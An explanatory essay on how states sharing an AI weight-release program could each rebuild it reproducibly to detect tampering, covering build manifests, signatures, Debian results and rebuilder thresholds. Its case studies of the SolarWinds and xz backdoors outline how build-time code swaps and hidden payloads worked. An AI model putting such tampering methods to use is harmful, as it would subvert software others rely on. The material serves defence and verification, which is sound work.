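# How Rival States Could Each Rebuild Shared AI Enforcement Software, and What Happens When a Rebuild Does Not Match

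## What the states would rebuild and what a match proves

An international agreement on artificial intelligence may need software to carry it out. If several states decide jointly who may use a powerful AI model, or how much computing power a company may use to train one, enforcement software has to check for their approvals and then unlock the model or the machines. A state that distrusts its partners will worry that someone altered this software before it reached the machine that runs it. One way to check is for each state to rebuild the software independently. Each state converts the human-readable source code into runnable form in its own facility, using tools that all have agreed on, and checks whether the result is identical, bit for bit, to the copy in use. The technique comes from open-source software, where volunteers have developed it for more than a decade.

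Suppose seven states jointly control one AI model. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The weights are stored encrypted on a shared control system. A release program on that system provides the decryption key only when at least five of the seven governments have signed a request.

The example is invented but close to a published proposal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note labeled work in progress, proposes splitting the encrypted weights of a joint model among the founding states, so that decryption needs the consent of two-thirds of them, or five of seven in this example. The aim is to stop the strongest member (in the note, the United States) from taking the model for itself. This safeguard works only if the release program enforces the threshold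 correctly. If the program releases the weights after four approvals, or counts one particular signature as five, the safeguard fails and most of the governments will not know it.

### From source code to a running device

Programmers write the release program as source code, which is text in a programming language. The rule about five approvals takes perhaps one readable line. A processor cannot run source code, so a program called a compiler, with the help of linkers and libraries, translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. The compiler and these other tools make up the toolchain. Engineers identify a binary by its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. Changing "five" to "four" in the source code may alter only one byte among millions in the binary, but the hash will be completely different.

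Even if reviewers check every line of the release program's source code, they therefore cannot be sure that the control system runs that program. Anyone may inspect open-source code, but almost everyone runs binaries that somebody else compiled. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) point out in *Reproducible Builds* that an attacker can modify sound code during compilation or distribution. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes proving that a given binary came from given, unmodified source as "a hard task".

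For the release program, the path from text to running machine would look like this:

1. Reviewers from the seven states read the source code and agree on one exact version.
2. A build team compiles that version into a binary.
3. Operators install the binary on the control system, where it becomes the deployed binary.
4. When the program starts, the processor hashes the code it has loaded and signs the result with a key specific to that chip.
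5. Each government compares the signed hash with the value it expects.

Rebuilding checks whether the binary was built from the agreed source. The signed report and the final comparison are together called remote attestation. They rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to access.

Attestation does not replace a rebuild. *Dstack* (2025), which describes one system for running software in such environments, explains that attestation can show which file is running but not that the file corresponds to its claimed source. Someone has to supply the expected hash, and if the developer supplies it, a match confirms only that the running file is the one the developer hashed.

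*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) states the full check compactly. The source is *e*, the build procedure is β, and the measurement (the hashing that the processor performs) is μ. To check another party's device, a party rebuilds the program and computes the expected value, μ(β(*e*)), on its own machine, then compares it with the value in the device's signed report. This works only if β turns the same source into the same bytes for everyone, which engineers call a reproducible build.

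Few developers release software that outsiders can rebuild and match, even when its main appeal is that the customer need not trust the operator. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software built for trusted execution environments. For 88, the developers did not provide source code with build instructions, a reference value to compare a rebuild against, or either one. Of the other 27, two would not compile because components they depended on were no longer available. Only ten produced the right hash, three of them after the developers shared non-public information.

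One obstacle that Wilde and colleagues found is that some developers compile secrets into the protected program, so no outsider can reproduce it. For all seven states to be able to rebuild the release program, it would have to receive its key material after it starts, so that the binary contains nothing that any state must hide from the others.

### What a match proves

Suppose one of the seven governments compiles the agreed source at home and gets a file with the same hash as the deployed binary. It then knows that the deployed binary is what this source yields under these tools and these settings, and that nobody slipped anything extra into the file along the way. Whatever the reviewers established about the source now holds for the binary too, so far as the government can trust the compiler. (A subverted compiler can insert a backdoor that appears in no source code, and seven states that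 all use it will all get a match.)

The standard is deliberately strict. Wilde and colleagues distinguish bit-by-bit reproducibility from a weaker, semantic kind, in which two binaries differ but behave alike. Two officials can check for a bit-by-bit match in a minute by comparing hashes. Establishing that two different binaries behave alike takes expert analysis, which rival states can dispute for a long time.

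A match does not show that the source is harmless, because every honest rebuild will reproduce any flaw in it. The defence is to review the source, but reviewers can miss a flaw even when everything is open. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on building treaty controls into AI chips, worry about weaknesses that a designer plants and a later reader cannot easily spot. They mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose requiring designers to justify each choice to the other states, since a choice with a hidden purpose is harder to defend against the alternatives. For the release program, the states would have to debate the source while it is being written, before anyone compiles it.

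Settings are easier to overlook. If the release program reads its threshold of five from a separate file, along with the seven governments' public keys, an operator can change the five to a two and all seven states will still reproduce the binary. The threshold and keys therefore have to be either in the source code or in what the device measures. The states would also have to agree on which measurements to check. Intel's TDX, a common trusted execution environment, reports five, and software can update four of them while the machine is running.

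A match in a government laboratory also does not show what the control system is running. Attestation is meant to show that, but it depends on the chip. A compromised processor could sign the hash of the verified file while running a different one, and rebuilding the software would not reveal this. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2026, cites researchers who built a hardware backdoor by altering only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged, and the alteration is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also doubts that rival states would trust commercial chip vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or their own.

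### SolarWinds and xz

Two real attacks show how much depends on where the attacker gets in.

In December 2020 the public learned that intruders had planted a backdoor in Orion, a network-monitoring product made by the American company SolarWinds. The backdoor led to a severe breach across several branches of the US government. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of a SolarWinds build server by the security company CrowdStrike, describes how the intruders planted it. Their malware checked every second whether the tool that compiles Orion was running. When it was, the malware replaced a single source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained the backdoor. It verified hashes before the swap so that a faulty replacement would not break the build and alert the developers. The intruders also wrapped their code in instructions that suppressed compiler warnings. After the build finished, the malware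 restored the original file.

A SolarWinds developer who checked the stored source after the build would have found nothing wrong with it. The company digitally signed the backdoored software and sent it out through its normal updates (Krebs on Security, 2021), so checking the signature would not have exposed the backdoor either. A rebuild would have, because compiling the stored source on a clean machine would have produced a file without the backdoor, and its hash would have differed from that of the released file.

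That verdict assumes that the Orion build was reproducible and that an outside rebuilder could get the source code of a commercial product. It also assumes a clean machine. The malware tampered with any Orion build it detected on the infected server, so a second build there would have received the same backdoor and matched. This is a fairly strong argument for the seven states to rebuild in separate facilities, on machines that no common administrator can reach.

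The xz attacker inserted a backdoor further upstream. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools present on a large share of Linux systems. A contributor under the name Jia Tan, probably a pseudonym, started helping the project in 2021 and later became a co-maintainer. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs what followed. In February 2024 Jia Tan added compressed test files to the public repository, two of which hid the backdoor and the code for injecting it. The injection was triggered by a malicious version of a build script, build-to-host.m4, which Jia Tan put only in the release package and not in the repository. The release package is an archive of the source that maintainers prepare by hand and upload for Linux distributions to compile. When a distribution built from the package, the script unpacked the hidden code and linked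 it into a library that the remote-login server on some systems loads. Whoever held the right private key could then run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the cause, and disclosed it on the oss-sec mailing list on March 29, 2024.

Anyone who rebuilt xz from that release package would have got the same result, including the backdoor. Lins and colleagues note that a reproducible build process does not help if the source package is already compromised. Rebuilding could still have exposed the difference between the package and the repository. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025), a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, compiled xz once from the release package and once from the repository and compared the resulting libraries. They were identical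 at first because the backdoor activated only on certain other distributions, and one of its checks was for an environment variable that NixOS does not set. After Malka set the variable, the library built from the package was 48 kilobytes larger than the other and contained a function name known from analyses of the attack.

The comparison therefore catches such an attack only if the malicious code changes the output and the attacker keeps the trigger out of the repository. If Jia Tan had also put the trigger script there, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. The payload was already in the public code, in compressed test data that reviewers were unlikely to read.

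For the release program, this means that the files the states build from matter as much as the compiling. All seven states should build from the exact files their reviewers read, not from a package that someone has prepared from them. Open-source practice is a bad guide here. Lins and colleagues found that only 10 of roughly 61 important Debian packages relied directly on the archive generated automatically from the repository. The review must also cover build scripts and any data file whose contents a person cannot read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) also suggests isolating the phases of a build from one another. The xz attack depended on the compile phase opening test files, so a build that forbids this would have left the backdoor out.

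### Why a state would want its own rebuild

Ordinary users do not need to compile anything because, as Wilde and colleagues note, a few skilled people can do it and publish the hashes. This arrangement assumes that those people are honest and free of pressure, and rival governments cannot safely assume either. Any of the other six states might have a reason to report a match that it did not get. A state that compiles the release program at home does not have to trust anyone else's signature or report about the step from source to binary. The procedure is also undemanding by arms control standards, since the state needs the source, the list of tools and the hash, and no inspector has to enter another state's territory.

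A reproducible build protects no one until independent parties rebuild the software and compare the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) observes that very few parties do this, even for widely used programs that are already reproducible.

Cankaya would set an even stricter standard. The MIRI paper assumes that the opposing sides are states with the best hacking capabilities in the world. Its list of what each side should treat as untrusted, even after inspection, includes any software that is "neither formally verifiable, nor made domestically by the relying party". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says, and it is practical mainly for small programs.

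Whether rebuilding shared source code at home would satisfy this rule is debatable, because the state would have made the binary itself but foreigners may have written much of the code. A strict reading would favor separate national programs. Cankaya's design leans that way, with each side running its own hardware and software and releasing a result only when they agree. Aarne and Petrie are less worried about software, which they expect to be among the easier components to check after the fact. Their strongest doubts are about physical protections against tampering.

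A release program that does little more than count valid signatures might be small enough to satisfy the rule by proof. If the proof is about the source code, the states still need a way to show that it also holds for the deployed binary, and a rebuild is an obvious candidate.

None of this is existing practice between states. Cankaya calls the MIRI paper a working draft and asks readers to point out errors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, argues that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but one scheme it describes would first require them to build and install special verification hardware and create a data centre that both sides have checked. No group of governments is known to share a release program, let alone rebuild one. The nearest precedent is Britain's attempt to rebuild the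 network software of the Chinese company Huawei.

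## Getting identical output from builds in different countries

When engineers in two countries compile the same source code and get different files, the cause is usually a mundane difference in another input to the build, such as the time of day, the name of a folder, or a slightly newer library. Compilers mostly give the same output for the same input, so the files should match if the states record all of these inputs and fix them in advance, though most of the work is in finding them.

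### One national rebuild

When one of the seven states wants to check a new version of the release program, its engineers begin with the build manifest, the agreed list of every input to the build and its hash. They can download the source files and tools from anywhere, even a rival's server, because a matching hash shows that a file is the right one. They hash each file on a domestic machine and compare the result with the manifest. They stop if a hash does not match or if they find a file that the manifest does not list.

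Next they copy the files to an offline machine that their own government bought and runs. Starting from a clean system, they install only the listed tools, put the source in the agreed folder, apply the agreed settings and run the agreed commands. They hash the resulting file and compare that hash with the hash of the deployed binary. It makes sense to do all this on two machines, since a state whose own builds differ should fix that before it suspects anyone else.

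Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, already does something close to this for tens of thousands of packages. As Levsen (2026) explains in *reproduce.debian.net*, when one of Debian's official machines compiles a package, it also writes a file listing what it used. A separate service reads that file, recreates the same environment, recompiles the source and compares the result, bit for bit, with the package that users download. Rival states would do better to agree on the list before anyone builds, rather than take it from an official build as Debian does, so that no single state controls what counts as an input.

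### What the manifest must contain

The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across open-source software, leaves it to a program's authors to define which features of the build environment matter. For the release program, the manifest would have to fix:

- every source file, build script and data file;
- the compiler, linker, libraries and other tools, as exact files and not just version numbers;
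- the type of processor to compile for, and all compiler options;
- the folder, date, time zone and language settings that the build should use;
- the commands, their order, and how many may run at once;
- the output file that the states will compare, and the hash function.

If the list omits an input, the best outcome is a failed build, because then everyone notices. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, an open-source Android app store, had earlier confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still compiled, and missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of those that compiled, 94% still matched. F-Droid's sample build recipe suggests how this happens. It can identify the app's source by an exact hash, but it installs the Java tools with a command that takes whichever version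 Debian's server offers that day. In an earlier study, over 99% of packages for Nix, a system that preserves build environments more carefully, could still be rebuilt. Each of the seven states should therefore store its own copy of every input for as long as the release program is in use.

A build can also succeed with the wrong input. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Python package tidesurf. Its developers had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C. The source did not specify a version, so the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different C code. No step failed, so the mismatch was the only sign of the problem.

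Downloads during the build are especially troublesome because the output can depend on the day the build is run. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that in May 2026 a developer noticed that Arch Linux's rebuild of the search tool grep matched the official package, but the developer's own rebuild did not. The build downloaded translations of grep's messages from a remote server. On a machine without a network connection, the download would have failed, and the engineers would have known at once that the manifest was incomplete.

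### Why outputs differ, and how to fix them

Levsen's slide on the common reasons for a mismatch has the word "timestamps" six times, then "build paths" twice, then "all the rest". A program that displays its own build time is the simplest case. In the language C, one line is enough:

```c
printf("Release program, built %s %s\n", __DATE__, __TIME__);
```

The compiler replaces the two names in capitals with the current date and time. Suppose engineers in Ottawa and Tokyo compile this line at the same instant, each with their clock set to local time.

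| Setting | Text in the Ottawa binary | Text in the Tokyo binary |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed date | Dec 14 2026 09:30:05 | Dec 14 2026 23:30:05 |
| SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1672531200 | Jan 1 2023 00:00:00 | Jan 1 2023 00:00:00 |

Without an agreed date, the two files contain the same machine instructions and differ in only two characters of the message, but their hashes do not match.

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is an environment variable, a setting that programs can read when they start. It holds a date, usually that of the last change to the source, as the number of seconds since the beginning of 1970. Reproducible Builds (2015) published it as a standard, and the two main open-source C compilers, GCC and Clang, now use it in place of the clock. The value in the table stands for midnight on January 1, 2023, Greenwich time. The documentation for U-Boot, a small program that starts up devices, uses the same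 value as an example because U-Boot also displays its build date.

Resetting every machine's clock before the build would not be enough. As the project explains in *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, long builds take varying amounts of time, so a tool that runs near the end would still read a different time on each machine. The variable works only with tools that read it, so the states would have to check each tool in the manifest. Leaving the date out of the program altogether is safer. The project has so far found that something else, such as a version number, would serve every purpose of an embedded date better.

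The other usual causes have equally plain remedies.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | The compiler copies the full path of each source file into debugging data or error messages | Build in the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler replace the path |
| File order | The system lists a folder's files in an order that depends on the disk format, and the linker joins them in that order | Sort the list by a fixed rule |
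| Parallel jobs | Several jobs run at once, and whichever finishes first comes first in the output | Assemble the results in a fixed order, or run one job at a time |
| Random values | A tool or library inserts a random number during the build | Use a fixed number, or generate it when the program starts |
| Processor-specific code | The compiler detects the local processor and uses instructions that other models lack | Name one target processor in the manifest |
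| Details of the machine | A tool records the user name, host name or system version | Supply fixed values, or remove the record |

Developers sometimes put random values in a build deliberately. In April 2026, Reproducible Builds reported that one of its developers had complained about Rust programs that embed random bytes at build time as a secret, to make one kind of denial-of-service attack harder. The developer pointed out that most users download these programs already compiled, so the secret is public anyway. Generating the bytes at start-up instead would make the build reproducible and the program more secure.

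Differences between build machines can change the output even after careful preparation. Debian's tests of a package called condor gave inconsistent results until a developer found that the build was copying the version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, into its output. Engineers often build software inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools, but a container uses the kernel of the machine it runs on. Two identical containers could therefore have produced different output here if their machines had different kernel versions.

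The states can look for such problems before any real rebuild by deliberately varying the build conditions. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) recommends reprotest, a tool that builds a program twice under different conditions and shows the differences. Another tool, disorderfs, makes the file system behave unpredictably to expose builds that depend on file order. For the release program, it makes sense to vary everything in testing, fix whatever breaks, and then hold everything constant for the official rebuild.

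### Signatures and secret keys

A government's digital signature on the release program shows that the government approved that exact file. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, so if the signature is stored inside the file, nobody else's rebuild can match it.

Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes some workarounds. Developers can publish the signature so that rebuilders can paste it into their own copies. Rebuilders can instead strip the signature from the official file or compare the files with a tool that skips it. Stripping or skipping the signature is risky between rivals, because a tool that leaves out too much could hide bytes that change what the program does.

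The seven states can avoid the problem by keeping signatures in separate files. The binary is then the same for everyone, and each government signs the binary's hash. In a 2014 discussion titled *concrete steps for improving apt downloading security and privacy*, Debian's developers similarly wanted detached signatures on build records so that several parties could sign the same record. Officials may need persuading. Levsen (2023), in *hiding data/code in Android APK embedded signatures*, quotes the computer scientist David A. Wheeler on someone who called reproducible builds a security vulnerability because they mistakenly assumed that signatures have to be inside the executable.

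Some hardware requires an embedded signature, and pasting is then the best workaround. The states would first compare the unsigned file, then each would paste the published signature into its own copy and compare again. Making the signing process repeatable would not help, since a rebuilder would still lack the private key. Wheeler has also warned that naive ways of making it repeatable can reveal that key.

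Secret keys also have to stay out of the file. Otherwise the seven states would get seven different hashes, and anyone who obtained a binary could try to extract the secret from it. To release a bit-for-bit reproducible system image in April 2026, Arch Linux developers had to remove the keys that its package manager uses, so the package manager does not work without further setup. The release program would likewise be unable to decrypt anything when it starts. Each government would send its share of the key only after checking the processor's signed report.

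### How reliable this is now

Debian is the best evidence that the method works on a large scale. Its release team began enforcing it on May 9, 2026. Newly uploaded packages normally move into a collection called testing, which becomes Debian's next stable release, code-named forky. As the team announced in *bits from the release team*, the software that controls this step now blocks new packages that the rebuilding service cannot reproduce. It also blocks a new version of a package if the service could reproduce the earlier version but cannot reproduce the new one.

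Gevers (2026), who wrote the announcement, added in a follow-up that developers can request an exception to the rule if they explain why they cannot fix the problem. The team can also exempt whole classes of package, as it does for the small packages that Debian's installer uses, and it can ignore the results for particular types of processor. Older packages that have never reproduced may stay for now.

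In May, Levsen reported results from rebuilding the files that Debian distributes. For forky, 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors passed, with 512 source packages failing. The pass rate was 98.3% for packages that do not depend on the processor type and about 91% for each of two less common processor types. Debian also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the conditions. In June, Reproducible Builds recorded a 95.4% pass rate on that test for forky on PC processors, with 3.3% of packages giving different output and 0.9% failing to compile. Gevers regards the first kind of test as the one that matters to users, though some people call it easy, and it is also the relevant one for the seven states.

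Results are much worse where developers compile software on their own machines and upload it. In August 2026 Solarin and colleagues published a study of 34,005 packages from four such collections: Crates.io for the language Rust, npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. Their automated system used only public information. For each package it tried to identify the right version of the source, worked out which tools and commands to use, rebuilt the package and compared the result with the published file. It did not require bit-for-bit identity and accepted differences in things like file dates and documentation. It could verify between 25% and 80% of the sampled packages, depending on the collection. Among rebuilds that finished, roughly 53% to 87% passed.

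Unpredictable compilers explain little of this. When the system built the same package twice, the two results were identical in 93% to 100% of cases. So the rebuilds nearly always agreed with each other, and where they disagreed with the published file it was mostly because the system had not recovered what the developer had really done. Solarin and colleagues analyzed 134 mismatched packages and identified 185 causes:

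- 47 were different versions of build tools or dependencies;
- 38 were changes that automated release scripts had made to the source before compiling;
- 28 were extra files that such scripts had generated;
- 18 were timestamps that nobody had fixed.

The other causes included differing folders and the wrong version of the source. An AI coding agent did much of this analysis and accepted a cause if correcting it made the files more alike, so some attributions may be incomplete.

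The researchers reran the developers' own release scripts for 210 packages, and five improved at all. Only one became an exact match, because its script happened to specify the version of the compiler tools.

Bit-for-bit identity is an even harder test. A separate study of 12,180 Python releases, which Reproducible Builds summarized in July 2026, found that two automated rebuilding systems produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. When the researchers used a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, they could accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Rival states that adopted such a tool would again have to argue about which differences are harmless.

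### What carries over to a small enforcement program

The release program would be easier to reproduce than almost any of these packages. The states would design the build themselves and record all of it from the start, so they would not have to guess which tools somebody used. They could also refuse to install any version until it matched, which Debian cannot yet do with the old packages its users rely on. Levsen told Debian's developers that "100% reproducible is a political decision and nothing technical." That is probably too strong for a whole operating system (Levsen's own projection put the last failures at around 2031), but it seems about right for one program that its owners can rewrite at will.

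Solarin and colleagues found that a package's size had only a slight effect on whether they could verify it, while the way its developers built it mattered a great deal. Packages with code compiled for a particular processor did especially badly, and the release program would probably contain such code. But Debian is full of compiled code and still reaches 97%, which suggests that unrecorded compilers and settings cause more of the trouble than compiling itself. Cascadian gives a smaller but encouraging example, in which developers built Mes, a simple C compiler, on three different Linux distributions and got identical files.

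The software around the program is a bigger worry. A processor's signed report may cover a whole system image, including the operating system and libraries, all of which the states would then have to reproduce. A study of 2,000 public projects that use Docker, a common system for packaging a program and everything it needs into such an image, found that 56% produced an image and that only 2.7% of those images were bit-for-bit reproducible without changes. After the researcher changed the configuration, 78.7% still were not, Reproducible Builds reported in February 2026. The states would want an image with as little in it as possible, and the manifest would have to cover every file.

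Urgent repairs are another weakness. For trixie, Debian's current stable release, Levsen reported a pass rate of 95.6% on PC processors overall but only 82.7% for security updates. Only 15 source packages account for the security update failures, so the gap may not mean much. But a state that needs a flaw fixed by tomorrow will not want to spend a week looking for a stray timestamp. An urgent fix is less likely to cause a mismatch if it changes only the release program's source and leaves the tools and settings alone.

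A build that matches on the day of release can also stop matching later, as the grep case showed. The developer who found that problem suggested rebuilding packages at lengthening intervals even after they have passed. The seven governments could do the same with the release program, say after a month, six months and a year. If their stored tools had stopped working, they would find out while the engineers who wrote the manifest were still around to ask.

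## How many rebuilders are needed

A government that compiles the release program itself and trusts its own engineers and machines needs no other rebuilder. The other six states' reports become useful if its own build does not match. If all six report a match, the government probably made a mistake in its build, unless all six are lying.

A lone rebuilder cannot check whether everyone else received the same source. agwa.name's *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025) describes this problem. Its author, who does not work for Google, rebuilds Google's tools for the programming language Go and had reproduced all 2,672 published versions by October 2025. Google runs the same check and publishes the results, but that does not help anyone who suspects Google. Google could still send this one rebuilder source code with a backdoor, and the build would match a binary with the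 same backdoor. The author therefore publishes the hash of every source archive so that others can compare it with theirs. The seven governments can likewise publish and compare the hash of their build manifest.

Some parties will have to rely on others' rebuilds. A small state may have no suitable facility, and a company that runs a data centre may not be allowed to see the source. The control system also relies on others' rebuilds if it installs a new version only after enough governments have signed reports of a match. Somebody therefore has to decide how many reports are enough, even if all seven states rebuild.

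### Deriving the threshold

Let *n* be the number of rebuilders, *f* the largest number of them that may be lying or compromised, and *k* the number of matches the relying party requires.

Suppose first that someone has swapped in a false binary, one that the agreed source does not produce. The honest rebuilders report a mismatch, but all *f* of the others may report a match. The relying party is safe only if *k* is at least *f* + 1, because any *k* matches must then include at least one from an honest rebuilder.

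Now suppose the binary is genuine. The *n* − *f* honest rebuilders report a match, while the dishonest ones may report a mismatch or stay silent. If *k* is larger than *n* − *f*, the dishonest rebuilders can block a genuine binary forever.

So the threshold *k* must be from *f* + 1 to *n* − *f*, which requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 1. If two of seven states may be dishonest, *k* can be 3, 4 or 5. If three may be dishonest, only 4 works, and if four may be, no threshold works.

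| Matches required, out of seven | States needed to pass a false binary | States needed to block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Five matches looks like the right threshold for the release program, because the program releases the decryption key when five governments sign. If three matches were enough to install a new version, three governments could install a program that ignores the five-signature rule. That would take three dishonest states, one more than assumed, but the assumption could be wrong. Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, the notes of an October 2025 summit, also list "5 out of 7" as possibly good enough, without explaining why. In another session, Reproducible Builds concluded that the number depends on the software community and that users must be able to change it.

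The formula treats all rebuilders alike, but states have allies and rivals. If four of the seven are close allies who might lie together, *f* is 4. Requiring five matches would still keep a false binary out, since at least one match would have to come from outside the alliance, but the four allies could block any update. A few matches from rival states can be stronger evidence than many from allies. According to Reproducible Builds, Levsen said at the summit that if Russia, China and the United States agree on a build's output, it is probably fine.

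Some systems need more than 2*f* + 1 participants because they do more than compare builds. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) describes a software-update system in which a group of servers checks each release and records it in a public log. Some of the servers also rebuild the software, and this step needs only a threshold of honest ones. Keeping a single version of the log takes at least 3*f* + 1 servers, with 2*f* + 1 signatures on each entry, because a dishonest server can sign two conflicting entries and show them to different people. With seven servers and five signatures, any two sets of signers share at least three members. If no more than two servers are dishonest, at least one of those three is honest and will refuse to sign the second entry. Seven states that require five signatures could therefore also run such a log.

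Rebuild reports need no such overlap, because two honest rebuilders with the same manifest should never get different hashes. If they do, the derivation fails. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on AI models compressed to use less memory, gives an example from a pilot test. Honest parties could get three different files from the same version of the conversion software, depending on how they had built it, and the published file matched none of them. That file would have failed at any threshold, even if every rebuilder had been honest.

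### Unanimity

Requiring a match from every state would let a single honest state stop a false binary. It would also let any state block a genuine one by falsely reporting a mismatch, whether to delay a security fix or to win a concession elsewhere. The other states could not easily prove that it was lying about what happened in its own laboratory.

Accidents are a problem too. Suppose that ten states rebuild a genuine binary and each has a 2% chance of an innocent mismatch, independent of the others. The chance that at least one state fails to match is

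1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

so unanimity would block about 18% of good releases. If eight matches out of ten were enough, the figure would be less than 0.1%. For the seven states, unanimity would fail about 13% of the time, and a threshold of five about once in 3,800 releases.

The 2% is an illustration, and the true figure can be far higher. Nikitin and colleagues rebuilt 127 Debian packages and got a different hash from Debian's for 20 of them, although they had picked 100 of the 127 from packages that Debian listed as reproducible. Ordinary Python packages fail much more often. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tested two automated rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases. One tool produced no package for 32% of them, and the other for 43%. A state whose build fails in this way has no package to compare, so it counts against the threshold just as a mismatch would.

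Requiring fewer than *n* matching rebuilds helps only with isolated accidents. If the manifest omits an input that has changed since the original build, every state's rebuild may fail to match, and lowering the threshold from seven to five would not help.

It also creates a risk that the states will ignore the one government that noticed something. The control system would install the new version after five matches, even if one of the two remaining states had the only clean compiler. It seems sensible to let the update go ahead but still require the states to investigate every mismatch. What they should do when too few states match is a separate question.

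### Why more rebuilders stop helping

kpcyrd, in *rebuilderd*, the manual for a widely used rebuilding program, encourages people to join in because "the more people run rebuilders, the harder it is to compromise all of them." kpcyrd, the pseudonymous developer who wrote the program, is right as long as an attacker has to break into each rebuilder separately.

Suppose five rebuilders each have a 5% chance of being compromised. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are compromised is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that 0.5 percentage points of each rebuilder's risk come from something they all share, such as a compiler with a backdoor, and the other 4.5 are independent. The chance that all five are compromised is then about 1 in 200, roughly 16,000 times the earlier figure.

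| Rebuilders | Chance that all are compromised, if independent | The same, if a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 140 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 200 |

These inputs are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the pattern does not depend on them much. After the third rebuilder, nearly all the remaining risk is the shared part, which engineers call common-cause failure. Adding more rebuilders does not reduce this part, but halving it would nearly halve the total risk.

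If the relying party accepts three matches, an attacker needs to compromise only three of the five rebuilders. The chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 860 if the risks are independent, and about 1 in 170 if part of the risk is shared. The shared part still accounts for most of the risk, but for less of it than when all five must match.

A subverted compiler is the best-known common cause, but the rebuilding program itself can be another. If all seven states ran rebuilderd, a flaw that made it wrongly report matches would affect every report. The Go rebuilder is independent of Google, but it runs its builds on Amazon's cloud servers and reused Google's code to strip Google's signatures from the Mac versions. The rebuilder's author admitted to having "no clue" at first whether that code could also strip out a backdoor, and became confident in it only after studying the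 file format. The remedy for the states is to use different tools and suppliers, though how different these must be is a separate question.

### Copied results

A reported match is not evidence if the state that reports it never built the software. In most existing systems, the expected hash is public before the rebuilders start. For example, rebuilderd checks packages that a Linux distribution has already released. A state in such a system could sign the published hash and send it back.

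A state would not have to be hostile to copy the hash instead of rebuilding the software. Its engineers may have failed to get the build working and prefer not to say so, or they may assume that six other governments have checked already. *Flow* (2019), which describes a blockchain where some computers check the calculations of others, uses the term "Verifier's Dilemma" for this incentive to approve without checking. The incentive exists even when nobody colludes, so adding more checkers does not remove it. If three of five matching states copied the hash, only the other two rebuilt the software, and they may be the two dishonest ones.

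The states can make copying much harder by agreeing not to show any result until everyone has committed to one. Suppose that the build team also keeps its binary and hash secret at first:

1. Each state builds the program from the manifest and computes the hash of the result, *h*.
2. It picks a long random number *r*, called a salt, and computes *c* = H(state's name, program version, *r*, *h*), where H is the hash function. It signs *c* and sends it to the others. The build team does the same.
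3. Once everyone has all the commitments, each party reveals its *r* and *h*.
4. Everyone recomputes each *c* to check that nobody has changed an answer, and then compares the values of *h*.

The salt and the name are both necessary. If the commitment were just H(*h*), all honest states would send the same *c*. A state that had built nothing could copy *c*, wait for another state to reveal *h*, and then reveal the same *h*. The salt makes every commitment different, and the name stops a state from reusing another's commitment and salt as its own. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) uses the same kind of commitment for random draws. A participant that wanted to change its answer after seeing the others' would have to find a second input with the same hash, which a good hash function makes practically impossible.

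A state that has built nothing can still commit to a random value and later refuse to reveal it, but the other states will not count an unrevealed value as a match.

The procedure works only once for each version. The hash is public after the reveal, so any state that joins later, or that is supposed to repeat the build six months on, can copy it instead of rebuilding. In those cases, the states could ask for intermediate files. A compiler usually turns each source file into an object file, and the linker then joins these into the binary. The exact object files would be hard to recover from the finished binary alone.

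*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the output of AI models that run on strangers' computers, shows how to make such requests hard to evade. Each checker first commits to a single hash that covers all of its intermediate results. A random draw then determines which results it must disclose and prove were part of the commitment. A checker that did no work has a negligible chance of passing. In the states' version, a government might commit to 400 object files and then hand over ten drawn at random, which the others would compare with their own. No single government should control the draw, and the manifest would have to make both the object files and the binary reproducible.

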